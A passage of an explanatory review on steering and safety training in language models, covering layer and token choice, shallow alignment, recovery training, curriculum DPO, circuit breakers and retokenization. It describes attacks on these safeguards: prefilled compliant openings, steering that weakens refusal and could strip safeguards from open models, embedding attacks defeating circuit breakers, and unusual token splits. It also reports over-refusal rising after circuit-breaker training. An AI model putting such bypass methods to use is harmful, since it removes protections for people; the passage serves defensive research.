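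In Nelwan and Wicaksono's search, the earliest layers also contributed little. A third of the best combinations on Llama and 61% on Aya included an early layer, but adding one to the best two layers gained only 0.02 percentage points on Llama and 0.15 on Aya. Adding a middle layer instead gained 8.0 and 7.3 points.

Steering at more layers can also make the results worse. For one trait on Llama, steering at the best single fixed layer raised the probability of the matching answer from 81.7% to 89.2%, but steering at the three layers with the best individual effects lowered it to 73.6%. Each of the three layers was steered at full strength, so the combined effect was too strong for many prompts.

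### Steering many layers but not all

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, steer every layer that passes a simple test. They choose one direction d for the whole network and measure how far the average activations for harmful and harmless requests extend along it. They steer a layer only if the two values have opposite signs:

(average for harmful requests · d) × (average for harmless requests · d) < 0

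A layer with averages of −3 and 3 passes, while one with averages of 3 and 9 fails, although both pairs are six apart. In Qwen2.5 7B, the two groups overlapped near zero in the early layers, separated clearly in the middle layers and moved closer together again towards the end.

At the selected layers, the method rotates the activation within a plane instead of adding a vector. Rotation keeps the activation's length constant, which avoids the problem of a fixed vector being too weak at one layer and too strong at another.

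Dang and Ngo tested selective steering on eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families by weakening refusal rather than strengthening it. It usually changed refusal behaviour at least as much as earlier steering methods did, with much less damage. Perplexity stayed below their threshold for broken text on all eight models, while two earlier rotation methods often exceeded it, especially on small models. On Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy on 100 mathematics problems was 88% both without steering and with selective steering, but 0% with ordinary vector addition.

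The methods differ in how they change activations as well as where, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of layer choice. Dang and Ngo report, however, that dropping either the layer selection or the length-preserving rotation made the results much worse. They did not test for over-refusal, the expected side effect of using the same layers to strengthen refusal. Because the method can weaken refusal, people could also use it to remove the safeguards from an open model.

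### Using a rule on another model

No fixed depth has worked across models and behaviours. Wang and colleagues recommend steering roughly 50–75% of the way through a network, which fits their three models. But Billa's change from "London" to "Paris" worked later than that, at layer 22 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 13 of 16 in OLMo 2 1B. The function vector for capitals worked far earlier, at layer 4. The best layer may depend as much on what the vector represents as on the model.

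Rules that calculate a layer from activations are more flexible, but they do not transfer reliably either. In Nelwan and Wicaksono's tests on Llama, steering with LayerNavigator worked better than leaving the model unsteered in all 18 combinations of trait and number of layers, but on Aya it failed to do so in 8 of 18. Their own ranking network transferred fairly well between behaviours on the same model. On Llama, after training on five traits, it kept a median of 88% of its gain on the sixth.

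Billa's logit-lens scores from Qwen 1.5B predicted which concepts could be steered in Llama 8B, with a correlation of 0.85. An engineer can therefore use the smaller model to rule out concepts that are unlikely to work, but the scores do not identify the right layer in the larger model. Billa's main tests also covered only one-token answers, whereas a refusal or a leaflet is many tokens long.

A developer who wants to steer a single layer can try every layer. Testing 32 layers on 200 prompts takes 6,400 runs of the model, which is little computation compared with training it. Trial steering can also give better results than choosing layers by a score. Nguyen and colleagues compared standard TopoSteer with Nelwan and Wicaksono's method, which learns from trial steering. With TopoSteer, the average probability of the matching answer was 78.9% and the full evaluation took 8.4 minutes. With the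 other method, the probability was 81.3% and the evaluation took 15.9 minutes.

Scores are more useful for choosing several layers, since testing every set of three on 200 prompts would take 992,000 runs. A developer could use the scores to shortlist sets of layers, then test those sets on the model that will have the safeguard.

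## Steering the prompt, the first token or every generated token

An engineer who has chosen a layer still has to decide which tokens to steer there. With the 40-token request and the 260-token leaflet, the safeguard could add its vector at every request token, at only the last request token, at every answer token, or at all 300 tokens.

A chatbot predicts the first word of its answer while it processes the last token of the prompt, so steering only the generated tokens starts too late to affect whether the answer opens with "Sorry" or "Sure". A steering strength that suits one placement may also be wrong for another. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steered all the prompt tokens in their main experiments and adjusted the range of strengths they searched for each steering configuration.

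Many steering methods intervene on every generated token. This leaves the most room for side effects, and several papers from 2026 examine how much of that steering is necessary.

### How a changed token reaches later ones

Steering a single token can affect the whole answer because later tokens draw on it through attention. An attention head computes a key k and a value v from the residual stream at each token. A later token supplies a query q, and the head weights each earlier token j by how well its key matches that query:

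aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

output = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors. Steering a token changes both its key, which determines how much attention the token draws, and its value, which determines what the token contributes.

Zhu and Zhu use this to connect steering with prompting. An added instruction gives later tokens something new to attend to. Under their single-token theorem, changing a token already in the prompt can have the same effect on a head's output. Suppose the last request token has a weight of 3 and an added instruction token would have a weight of 1. To get the same effect without the instruction, the engineer has to change the last token's weight to 4 and its value to three quarters of its original value plus one quarter of the instruction's. It then adds as much to the sum of weights and the sum of weighted values as the two tokens would together. Such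 a change exists whenever some direction in the residual stream alters the token's weight but not its value.

The theorem covers one head in one layer, and it assumes the intervention leaves the query and all the other tokens' vectors unchanged. In a running model, a change at layer 15 changes the input to every higher layer. Different heads may also need different changes, but steering can add only one vector.

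A change built for one query also works for some later queries, but not all. For the rest, the mismatch grows at most in proportion to their distance from the queries where the change works. Imitating a longer instruction, or steering more tokens with the same vector, adds constraints and usually makes the match worse. Zhu and Zhu saw both patterns in the real attention computation of OLMo 3 7B, over 100 examples.

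Their exchange rate for trading positions against strength depends on how much attention each position draws. Suppose two tokens draw one quarter and three quarters of a head's attention, and the engineer wants to replace a push of strength 1 at both with a push at one of them. The first token alone would need a strength of 4, and the second alone a strength of 1.33. The error of the replacement satisfies

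error ≤ (|c| / 4) · [D(|λ| + |β|) + (λ² + β²) · ‖Vr‖]

where λ is the original strength, β is the strength at the single position, c is the change in attention score from adding the vector once, D is the largest distance between any two tokens' values, and ‖Vr‖ is the length of the change in value. If the vector does not affect attention scores, c is zero and the replacement is exact. Otherwise the squared strengths favour a token that already draws a lot of attention. In the example, λ² + β² is 17 for the first token and 2.8 for the second.

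One test replaced a push of strength 0.1 at 128 positions with a single push. Of the strengths tried for that single push, the predicted one gave the smallest average error in attention output.

### One push, then nothing

Zhu and Zhu built Prefix Steering on this idea. It steers the model only at the final prompt token, though a longer version also steers at the first four generated tokens. In one example, a user asked OLMo 3 7B how to adapt a published method to make a synthetic opioid. After steering at the final prompt token alone, the model wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse.

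The main tests used OLMo 3 at 7B and 32B, and Qwen3 at 1.7B and 14B. Three of the five tasks concerned content: refusing harmful requests from the HarmBench collection, writing positively and writing politely. The other two concerned the format of the final answer to a mathematics problem, which had to appear either in a box or as plain text. Zhu and Zhu measured lost capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, for the content tasks, and with the share of correct solutions for the format tasks.

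Zhu and Zhu found that steering one or five tokens often kept most of the control that came from steering every token and reduced capability less, though steering every token gave stronger control in some settings. On OLMo 3 7B, longer steering made responses to HarmBench modestly safer but lowered MMLU-Pro scores more. An ordinary written instruction worked well for positive writing, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better on safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models already tend to box their answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to override that tendency.

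The experiments on OLMo 3 7B also included steering strengths that fade over time and two methods that adjust the strength at each token. One of these, ACT, steers more strongly when a probe detects less of the desired behaviour. The alternatives gave more control on several tasks, but none consistently beat a short prefix on both control and capability.

The format results are the most surprising, because steering stopped before the solution began but still influenced its last line, up to 4,096 tokens later. The text of a refusal can keep the model refusing, but the opening words of a mathematical solution usually reveal little about how the answer will be formatted. More plausibly, steering affected the format because later tokens attended to the steered token. Blocking attention to that token once generation is under way would test this.

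The design of the experiments may favour short steering. Zhu and Zhu computed their vectors from activations at the final prompt token, and the one-token method applied each vector at that same position. Steering every token also applied it at generated tokens, where activations may be quite different. For the format tasks, the vector was the average difference that the written instruction made to activations at the final prompt token, so adding it there nearly restores the instruction.

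The choice of strengths was also coarse, since the additive method could use only 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 times the average length of an activation. At 10, the added vector nearly replaces the activation. The model might tolerate this at one token, because it can still read the request from the other tokens, but probably not over a long run of tokens. The best strength for steering every token could lie between two of these settings, in which case the comparison understates how well steering every token can work.

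None of the five tasks includes harmless requests that look dangerous, so the results do not measure how often a steered model would refuse them, such as a historian's question about how terrorist groups recruit. A model would lose points on MMLU-Pro for refusing exam questions, but few of those questions resemble a request for extremist material.

### Steering tokens at random

If steering once can be enough, steering every token must be partly redundant. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) measured this redundancy with a form of Bernoulli steering, which adds the vector at each token independently with probability p. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens achieved over 95% of the reduction in toxicity that came from steering all of them. Making neutral text fearful or sad required more steering, with 70% of the tokens giving over 75% of the full effect.

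They chose the strength for steering every token and used the same strength for the sparse versions. When they tuned the strength separately for each share of tokens steered, the best value tended to rise as the share fell, as the exchange rate would suggest.

The paper also tested steering only the first 32 or 64 tokens. This method randomly chooses once per text whether to steer, so at p = 0.5 it leaves half the texts unsteered. Comparing methods at the same p therefore puts it at a disadvantage. The table compares the methods on Gemma 2 2B by the share of tokens they steered. For steering the first 32 or 64 tokens, it uses p = 0.9, at which nearly every text is steered.

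| Tokens steered | Actual share | Reduction in toxicity score | Gain in probability of fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.7% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| First 32 | 27.4% | 0.230 | 0.070 |
| Random | 49.2% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| First 64 | 53.1% | 0.232 | 0.135 |
| Random | 86.9% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

The standard deviations are around 0.02 to 0.03, so small differences between rows are unreliable, but the two behaviours differ more clearly. Extending the window from 32 tokens to 64 left the reduction in toxicity unchanged but nearly doubled the gain in fear. Most of the reduction in toxicity came from early steering, while fear kept increasing with the number of steered tokens, wherever they were.

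### Choosing tokens by need

*Right Token, Right Time*, a second paper by much the same group, fixes the share of tokens and asks which ones to steer. It presents two gates, rules that decide at each token whether to add the vector. Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP) measures how far the current activation h already points in the desired direction u:

steer if h · u ≤ threshold

When the goal is to reduce toxicity, u points away from toxic text, so CFP steers the tokens that lean most towards toxic text. CFP's threshold is set on separate texts so that the gate fires at the chosen rate.

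CFP has no memory. It treats one off-target token in a harmless sentence like the tenth in a row. The second gate, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), keeps a running average of recent errors. It first rescales the alignment to a score s, measured in standard deviations from its typical value. With the settings used in the experiments, it then computes

error e = 0.75 − s

running average m = 0.8 · (previous m) + 0.2 · e

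probability of steering = p₀ + e + 0.2m, kept between 0 and 1

The constant p₀ sets the overall share of steered tokens. Suppose a token falls half a standard deviation short of the target after a stretch with no error. The running average rises to 0.1, and the probability of steering rises by 0.52. After a long run of such tokens, the average reaches 0.5, and the probability rises by 0.60. The running average therefore has a fairly small influence at these settings, and the decision depends mostly on the current token.

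The experiments again covered toxicity, fear and sadness on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Among methods that steered the same share of tokens, CFP and CLABS changed behaviour the most in all six combinations of model and target. Their advantage was largest at the smallest shares, where they had two to three times the effect of steering at random or where the model was uncertain about the next word. At larger shares, the methods' effects became more similar because they steered mostly the same tokens. CLABS achieved 89–92% of the full effect on fear and sadness when it steered about half the tokens.

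Choosing well which tokens to steer also preserved the quality of the writing. The table extends the earlier test on ordinary instructions, in which steering Gemma away from toxicity at every token raised perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2. The last three columns give the percentage of steered answers that GPT-5 mini preferred to the unsteered answer, counting ties as half.

| Gate | Perplexity, 20% steered | 50% | 80% | Preferred, 20% steered | 50% | 80% |
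|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.6 | 30.2 | 39.9 | 51.0 | 50.1 | 43.5 |
| Most uncertain tokens | 24.8 | 28.1 | 36.2 | 58.6 | 54.0 | 47.1 |
| CFP | 23.1 | 24.5 | 27.8 | 53.0 | 57.1 | 52.2 |
| CLABS | 22.8 | 23.9 | 26.5 | 52.5 | 56.2 | 51.0 |

Steering the 80% of tokens that CFP selected raised perplexity by 4.8 points, while steering all of them raised it by 18.2. Most of the damage from steering every token thus seems to come from steering tokens that were already on target. Steering uncertain tokens barely changed toxicity at that share, so it had little opportunity to spoil an answer, which would explain why it looks best in one column.

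The results depend on what the vector adds. When the researchers steered Gemma towards fear, even CFP's answers won only 42.4% of comparisons at the 80% share, because an answer that expresses fear often strays from the question.

A separate test on Gemma measured how much each part of CLABS contributes. With half the tokens steered and answers limited to 64 tokens, random steering reduced the toxicity score by 0.12. Steering in response to the running average alone reduced it by 0.15, to the current token alone by 0.21, and to both by 0.24. The standard deviations were 0.02 to 0.03, so the gain from using the current token is clear, but the further gain from adding the running average is less certain.

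A gate that responds to its own effects could overshoot and swing back and forth. *Right Token, Right Time* studies this with a simple linear model:

next s = φ · s + (1 − φ) · b + g · (1 if steered, 0 if not) + noise

The constant φ is the fraction of the alignment that carries over to the next token, b is the level without steering, and g is how far one push moves the alignment. At the settings above, the paper's sufficient condition for stability reduces to g ≤ φ.

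The proof also assumes that the formula for the probability never hits its limits of 0 and 1. In practice it probably hits them often, since a difference of one standard deviation in alignment changes the result by 1. If alignment is normally distributed with that standard deviation, at least 60% of tokens fall outside the range that the proof covers. The measured results are therefore better evidence for CLABS than the theorem is.

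### Copying what an instruction does

A third way to choose tokens is to imitate a prompt. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) took responses that a model had written under an instruction, such as to flatter the user. They ran these responses through the model with and without the instruction, and used the difference in activations to measure how strongly the instruction acted at each token. In Llama 3.2 3B, the difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, so steering with constant strength imitates a prompt poorly.

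Their replacement learns a strength for each token from the activation h at that token:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + c) · z

The vector z is the steering direction, and α sets the overall strength. Training determines z, the weights w and the constant c. One version of training makes the steered activations resemble those the instruction produces, and another makes the instructed response more probable. The method can steer at one layer or at all of them.

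The method outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks, especially when Heyman and Vandeputte counted only highly coherent text. It also compared favourably with written instructions on two of the three.

This result qualifies the analogy behind Prefix Steering. An instruction appears only at the start, but it affects the response unevenly, whenever later tokens attend to it. A steered prompt token can work the same way, because its altered keys and values remain available to later tokens. Steering the generated tokens adds a direct effect at each one, including those an instruction would barely have affected.

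### When a brief push is enough

In the linear model from *Right Token, Right Time*, the effect of every push fades. If 90% of the alignment carries over from each token to the next, 35% of a push remains after ten tokens and about 0.5% after fifty, so a single push could not affect the end of a 260-token leaflet. Since a single push clearly can affect the end of a refusal, the two kinds of behaviour seem to work differently.

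Steering toward a refusal can help most just before the critical window that Li and colleagues derived for harmful requests, because the model's own first words then lead it to continue refusing. Fear can rise or fall with each new sentence, so maintaining it requires repeated steering. Toxicity seems to fall in between, since steering the first 32 tokens achieved most of the available reduction.

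If a safeguard against the leaflet is meant to produce a refusal, acting once would therefore probably be enough. If it is meant to let the model discuss a violent group without starting to use the group's rhetoric, it would need to keep monitoring the text as it is generated. It would also need to do this for a response that turns harmful only after several hundred tokens, or for long reasoning before the answer.

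These papers do not settle how steering a single well-placed token compares with steering a well-chosen 10% of tokens. Zhu and Zhu tested chat models with one or five steered tokens. *Right Token, Right Time* steered at least 10% of tokens, which would be 26 tokens of the leaflet. Its two models had no chat training and so no strong tendency to refuse, and it did not compare its method with steering only at the start. The closest to a direct comparison is the test of ACT on OLMo 3 7B, in which neither approach was clearly better.

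The steering strength needed varies between prompts, which is a reason to keep some capacity for later correction. Gao and colleagues steered Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B towards 100 concepts and recorded the strength at which each concept first appeared in the output. For each prompt, they also computed the ideal change in activations by comparing the model's response with one that expressed the concept. For Gemma, prompts with similar ideal changes were no more likely to need similar steering strengths (correlation −0.034). They argue that this is unavoidable when a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, because many mixtures of concepts then produce the same overall change.

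A single push of fixed strength will be too weak for some requests and stronger than necessary for others, and the engineer cannot easily predict which. A gate that checks the activations after the push can at least detect when the push has failed. A natural design would combine the two, with one push at the last prompt token and further steering only if the response drifts.

Most of these tests involved no adversary. HarmBench supplied undisguised harmful requests, and the toxicity tests used offensive text that wasn't written to defeat the steering. A prefill would be a harder test of a one-token safeguard. If the safeguard steers the last token of the user's request, the attacker's "Sure, here is the leaflet:" comes after that token, so the steering no longer determines the opening words. It can still influence later words through attention, but the prefill also influences them, in favor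 of complying. If the safeguard instead steers the last token of the prefill, it can influence the next word, but the compliant opening stays in place.

A gate that operates throughout the response has more chances to correct an early mistake. But CFP and CLABS both measure alignment along a single direction, and an attacker could ask for the leaflet in calm, courteous prose that a toxicity gate would be unlikely to steer.

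## Safety training on the first tokens, later tokens and hidden layers

Like steering at the last prompt token, ordinary safety training is vulnerable to a prefill. Although it changes weights that the model uses for every token, it mostly affects the first few tokens of the response, which researchers call shallow alignment. If a response already begins with "Sure, here is the leaflet:", a shallowly aligned model tends to continue writing the leaflet.

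### How far safety training reaches into a response

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with their base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no safety training. They took 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer, and gave both models the request and the first part of the answer. At every position they compared the two models' predictions for the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

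KL = Σ c(v) · ln [c(v) / b(v)]

Here c(v) and b(v) are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is zero if the predictions are identical. For Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, it was large at the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much smaller afterwards, so later in the answer the chat models predicted the next token much as their base models did.

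Changing the opening of a model's response is enough to pass an ordinary safety test. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues started the base model's responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any training. With the same opening, the share for Gemma's base model fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

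Suppose training cuts the probability of a harmful response's first token from 0.5 to 0.0001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.9. The model will almost never start the response on its own, but it will still usually finish it if someone else supplies the first token. Real models are less extreme. Llama 2 7B Chat gave a harmful response 42.1% of the time when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, and 57.0% of the time when 40 were.

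Newer open models have done worse in such tests. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested four chat models with harmful openings. The attack success rate was 23.0% on Llama 2 7B and above 85% on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B.

### Adding protection later and guarding it at the start

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues proposed training the model to recover from a harmful start. Each example consists of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer and then a refusal, which the model learns to produce. They set k to 0 half the time and otherwise drew it evenly from 1 to 100. They further trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 such examples, along with harmless instructions and the model's original answers to them, which helped preserve its normal behaviour.

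| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's general helpfulness fell only slightly, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model on the AlpacaEval test dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%. The safety result also fits the two-mode formula that Li, Karan and Chen derived, in which a model recovers from a bad opening only if safe responses sometimes start with one.

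Recovery weakens as the harmful opening gets longer. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) repeated the training with harmful openings of exactly 50 tokens and compared it with further training on ordinary refusals.

| Length of the harmful opening in the test | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 80.4% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
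| Refusals after a 50-token harmful opening | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |

The protection extended past the 50 tokens used in training, but the attack success rate more than doubled between 50 and 100 tokens. For harm deeper in a response, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts extra tokens at which the model's own assessment is easier to read.

Shallow alignment also makes safety easy to lose when someone trains the model further. Qi and colleagues found that training on harmful examples changed the predictions for the first response tokens most, and that this undid the refusals. Their remedy is a modified training objective that penalises departures from the original model's predictions, strongly at the first five tokens and weakly after that.

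After Llama 2 7B Chat was trained on harmful examples, its attack success rate was 88.9% with the standard objective and 4.6% with the modified one. Even harmless training weakened safety. After Llama was trained to summarise dialogues, the rate was 23.4% with the standard objective and 3.2% with the modified one, and the modified objective produced summaries that were nearly as good. Llama learned mathematics less well with the modified objective, answering 37.4% of questions correctly instead of 41.7%, while Gemma learned it just as well.

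This second remedy suits a company that lets customers train a model on its servers, because the company controls the training objective. Someone who has downloaded the weights can use the standard objective instead.

### Why training concentrates on the opening

One cause is the training data. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example responses would not naturally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Training that rewards or penalises a model's own responses has a related gap, because once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces the later part of a harmful answer for training to penalise.

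That explains why models learn little about recovering from a bad start, but a typical refusal is dozens of tokens long, and training covers all of them. Lyu and colleagues argue that the later tokens teach the model very little. They base this on what they call autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue a response in the direction it has already taken. They formally assume that, for any small ε, there is a position after which the base model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε.

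A model gives every token a raw score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Training on a refusal minimises −ln p at each token, where p is the probability of the correct token. The slope of this loss with respect to the correct token's score is −(1 − p). Suppose the base model gives "I" a probability of 2% as the first word of its response, but gives "that" 99% after "I cannot help with". The size of the slope is then 0.98 for "I" and 0.01 for "that", so the training signal is 98 times weaker for "that".

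The proof generalises this. When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores barely change any of the probabilities. If C limits how strongly the weights can affect the scores, then at late positions

size of the gradient of the next-token probabilities < C · √(2ε)

Lyu and colleagues apply this bound to two standard training methods. Supervised fine-tuning makes the example refusals more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the safe response in each pair more likely relative to the harmful one. Both methods build their updates from these gradients, so most of each update comes from early tokens. This also applies to the harmful response in DPO. Its later tokens are predictable once it has begun, so training does little to suppress them.

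The first update hardly changes the late predictions, so the assumption still holds for the second update, with a slightly larger ε. Repeating this argument shows that the late predictions stay close to the base model's after any given number of updates, provided the learning rate is small enough for that number.

The assumption is much stronger than the evidence for it. Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave to the actual next token in refusals and harmful answers. This probability rose sharply after the first positions, as the argument requires, but only to about 0.5. With ε at 0.5, the bound becomes C and no longer shows that late gradients are small. The training signal at a token with this probability is about half its maximum. The proof also assumes a limit on the total amount of training, so it does not show that longer training must stay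 shallow. The argument supports a bias towards the opening tokens better than it supports a near-total absence of learning later on.

Even in this weaker form, the argument helps explain why recovery examples work. After several lines of a harmful answer, the base model gives "I cannot" a low probability, so the refusal provides a strong training signal deep in the response.

Bach and colleagues instead attribute the weak signal to token position, an account they call incomplete learning. In their view, early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive training signals from many parts of the response, while signals from later tokens weaken as they pass through a longer context.

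The first half of this is plausible, but the second is harder to accept for a transformer, because attention connects a late token directly to any earlier one, and the signal passes through the same number of layers at every position. The success of recovery training also favours the explanation based on predictability, because 256 examples would probably not have taught Llama 2 to refuse after 40 harmful tokens if late positions were inherently hard to train.

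To find where learning is incomplete, Bach and colleagues look for base-favoured tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. This indicator is doubtful because each model's probabilities add up to 1, so any difference between two models creates tokens that the base model favours. In harmful contexts, their count was highest where safety training had changed the model most, with about 45 such tokens at the first positions compared with 35 from position 15 onwards.

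Suppressing these tokens was effective all the same. During generation, the researchers lowered the score of each base-favoured token:

new score = chat score − α · (base score − chat score)

This amplifies the effect of safety training at each position. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the success rate of four-token harmful openings from 47.5% to 0.2%, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.0% to 66.8%. The chat model therefore still slightly favored safe continuations after a harmful opening, and amplifying that preference was enough to make nearly all of these openings fail.

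Running two models for every response takes a lot of compute, so Bach and colleagues also trained a single model to reproduce the effect. It learns to imitate a teacher whose scores are 1.2 times the chat model's minus 0.2 times the base model's, and a penalty further lowers the scores of base-favoured tokens. The success rate of harmful openings fell from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen 3 8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B. MMLU scores changed by less than one percentage point. On Llama 2 7B, the method worked about as well as training on recovery examples, with attack success rates of 0.5% and 0.8% respectively.

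### Suppressing unsafe text throughout the response

Safety training can affect later tokens more strongly even if it doesn't use recovery examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) kept the usual DPO loss but changed the order of the training data. It started from versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B whose safety training others had removed.

First, each model answered every request in the training set. A pair of safe and unsafe responses counted as easy if the model's own answer was closer in meaning to the safe one, and as hard if it was closer to the unsafe one. The researchers then trained in three stages, from easy to hard, and gradually added harder pairs within each stage. DPO discourages a model from moving far from a fixed reference model. After each stage, the newly trained model became the reference for the next one, which allowed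 the model to move further.

To see how deep the effect went, they took 200 unsafe responses and measured the suppression of each token:

suppression = log(probability before training) − log(probability after training)

Averaged over the three models, suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual in this field, a suppression of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 makes it about 8,100 times less likely. A token with a probability of 50% would fall to 1.8% at the standard DPO average and to 0.006% at the curriculum average. The suppression figures are averages of logarithms, so a few very strongly suppressed tokens can raise them considerably.

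Total suppression over the response was about three times as large with the curriculum as with standard DPO, compared with 2.7 times at positions 20 to 100. The curriculum therefore strengthened suppression by a similar factor throughout the response and did not shift it towards later tokens.

Harmful openings succeeded less often as a result:

| Training method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Yi 1.5 9B |
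|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 41.6% | 60.0% | 34.2% |
| Gradual admission of harder pairs only | 35.4% | 44.6% | 19.6% |
| Stages with new reference models only | 36.9% | 43.0% | 24.9% |
| Both | 29.1% | 23.5% | 15.3% |

Refusal of harmless requests that look dangerous stayed at or near zero, and scores on two capability tests changed by about three points at most. Kumar and colleagues attribute the improvement to the deeper suppression. It probably helps, but suppression of a particular text is an imperfect measure of safety, because a model can avoid the exact words of one unsafe response and still write another. Standard DPO already made the later tokens of unsafe responses about 27 times less likely, yet harmful openings still succeeded on a third to three fifths of attempts.

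### Circuit breakers

Suppressing words does not determine what happens inside the network. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) applied the training loss to hidden layers instead. They reasoned that attackers can word a request in endless ways, but a model must form similar internal representations whenever it writes harmful text. Training that disrupts those representations should therefore work regardless of the attack used.

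Their method compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. For harmful text, the loss at a chosen layer is

max(0, cosine similarity between the original and the new activation)

The loss on harmful text reaches zero when the new activation is at an angle of 90 degrees or more to the old one. For harmless conversations, the loss is the distance between the two activations, so minimising it preserves normal behaviour. At the start of training only the loss on harmful text counts, and by the end both losses have equal weight. For Llama 3 8B, the researchers kept the harmful responses in the training data but removed the requests that had led to them. The model learned to react to harmful text in its own response, even when nothing in the request had triggered a refusal.

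They applied the loss at layers 10 and 20 of Llama's 32. They tuned the method's settings on attacks from HarmBench's validation set, and their main text compares loss functions and training data. The results therefore show that these layers work, but don't show whether they work better than others. The choice fits the steering experiments. By layer 10 the model has probably formed some representation of the content, and the remaining 22 layers can carry the disruption to the output.

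In one test, the researchers placed the start of a harmful answer in the model's response and compared activations with and without circuit breakers. The activations were almost the same at layer 5 but diverged sharply from layer 10 on, where the researchers expected changes. This happened while the model was still processing the supplied text. After such a disruption, the model may refuse or produce incoherent text.

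| | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of harmful openings | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Average over ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Refusal of ordinary user requests | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| Conversation quality (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

Capability barely changed, but Llama refused almost three times as many ordinary requests. Part of the benefit may come from monitoring the whole response, which does not require changing the weights. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier on the original Llama's activations and stopped the response when it flagged any token. At the same rate of mistaken refusals, an average of 6.8% of attacks across five tests succeeded against the classifier, compared with 3.1% against circuit breakers. The attacks were not designed to evade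 the classifier, so it may be less robust than these results suggest.

Circuit breakers soon proved less robust than they had seemed in the original tests. In those tests, an attack that adjusts the vectors representing the input, instead of choosing words, succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to this kind of attack and reached a 100% success rate.

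Such an attack requires access to the model's internals, so someone using a chatbot over the internet could not carry it out. But the result undermines the claim that circuit breakers remove a model's ability to produce harmful text. The ability was still in the weights, and a better search was enough to elicit it. Developers who release weights publicly should therefore not rely on this kind of training alone.

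### Matching outputs, one layer or every layer

Circuit breakers leave open how many layers to train. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, compared several answers in a different setting. A model normally receives text split into tokens in one standard way, but many other splits are possible. For example, "leaflet" could arrive as "leaf" and "let", or letter by letter. Models usually still understand the text, but an unusual split can stop them from refusing.

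The researchers trained models to treat unusual splits of a prompt like the standard one. A frozen copy of the model reads the standard version, and the model in training learns to match it while reading the unusual version. It can match the copy's outputs, meaning its next-token predictions along a response of up to 128 tokens. Or it can match activations at the last prompt token, with the loss

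average over the chosen layers of ‖new activation − original activation‖² / ‖original activation‖²

The division keeps later layers from dominating, because the residual stream grows with depth. Both versions were trained on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

The table shows results for OLMo 2 7B, which has 32 layers, from one training run per row. "Attack success" refers to prompts with splits chosen to defeat each model. The last column refers to harmless requests that look dangerous, from a set called XSTest.

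| What training matched | Attack success, most likely response | Attack success, sampled responses | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.0% | 45.8% | 6.5% |
| Outputs | 1.0% | 1.9% | 9.7% |
| Layer 32 | 5.0% | 4.1% | 9.0% |
| Layers 8, 16, 24 and 32 | 3.5% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| All 32 layers | 1.0% | 0.9% | 7.9% |

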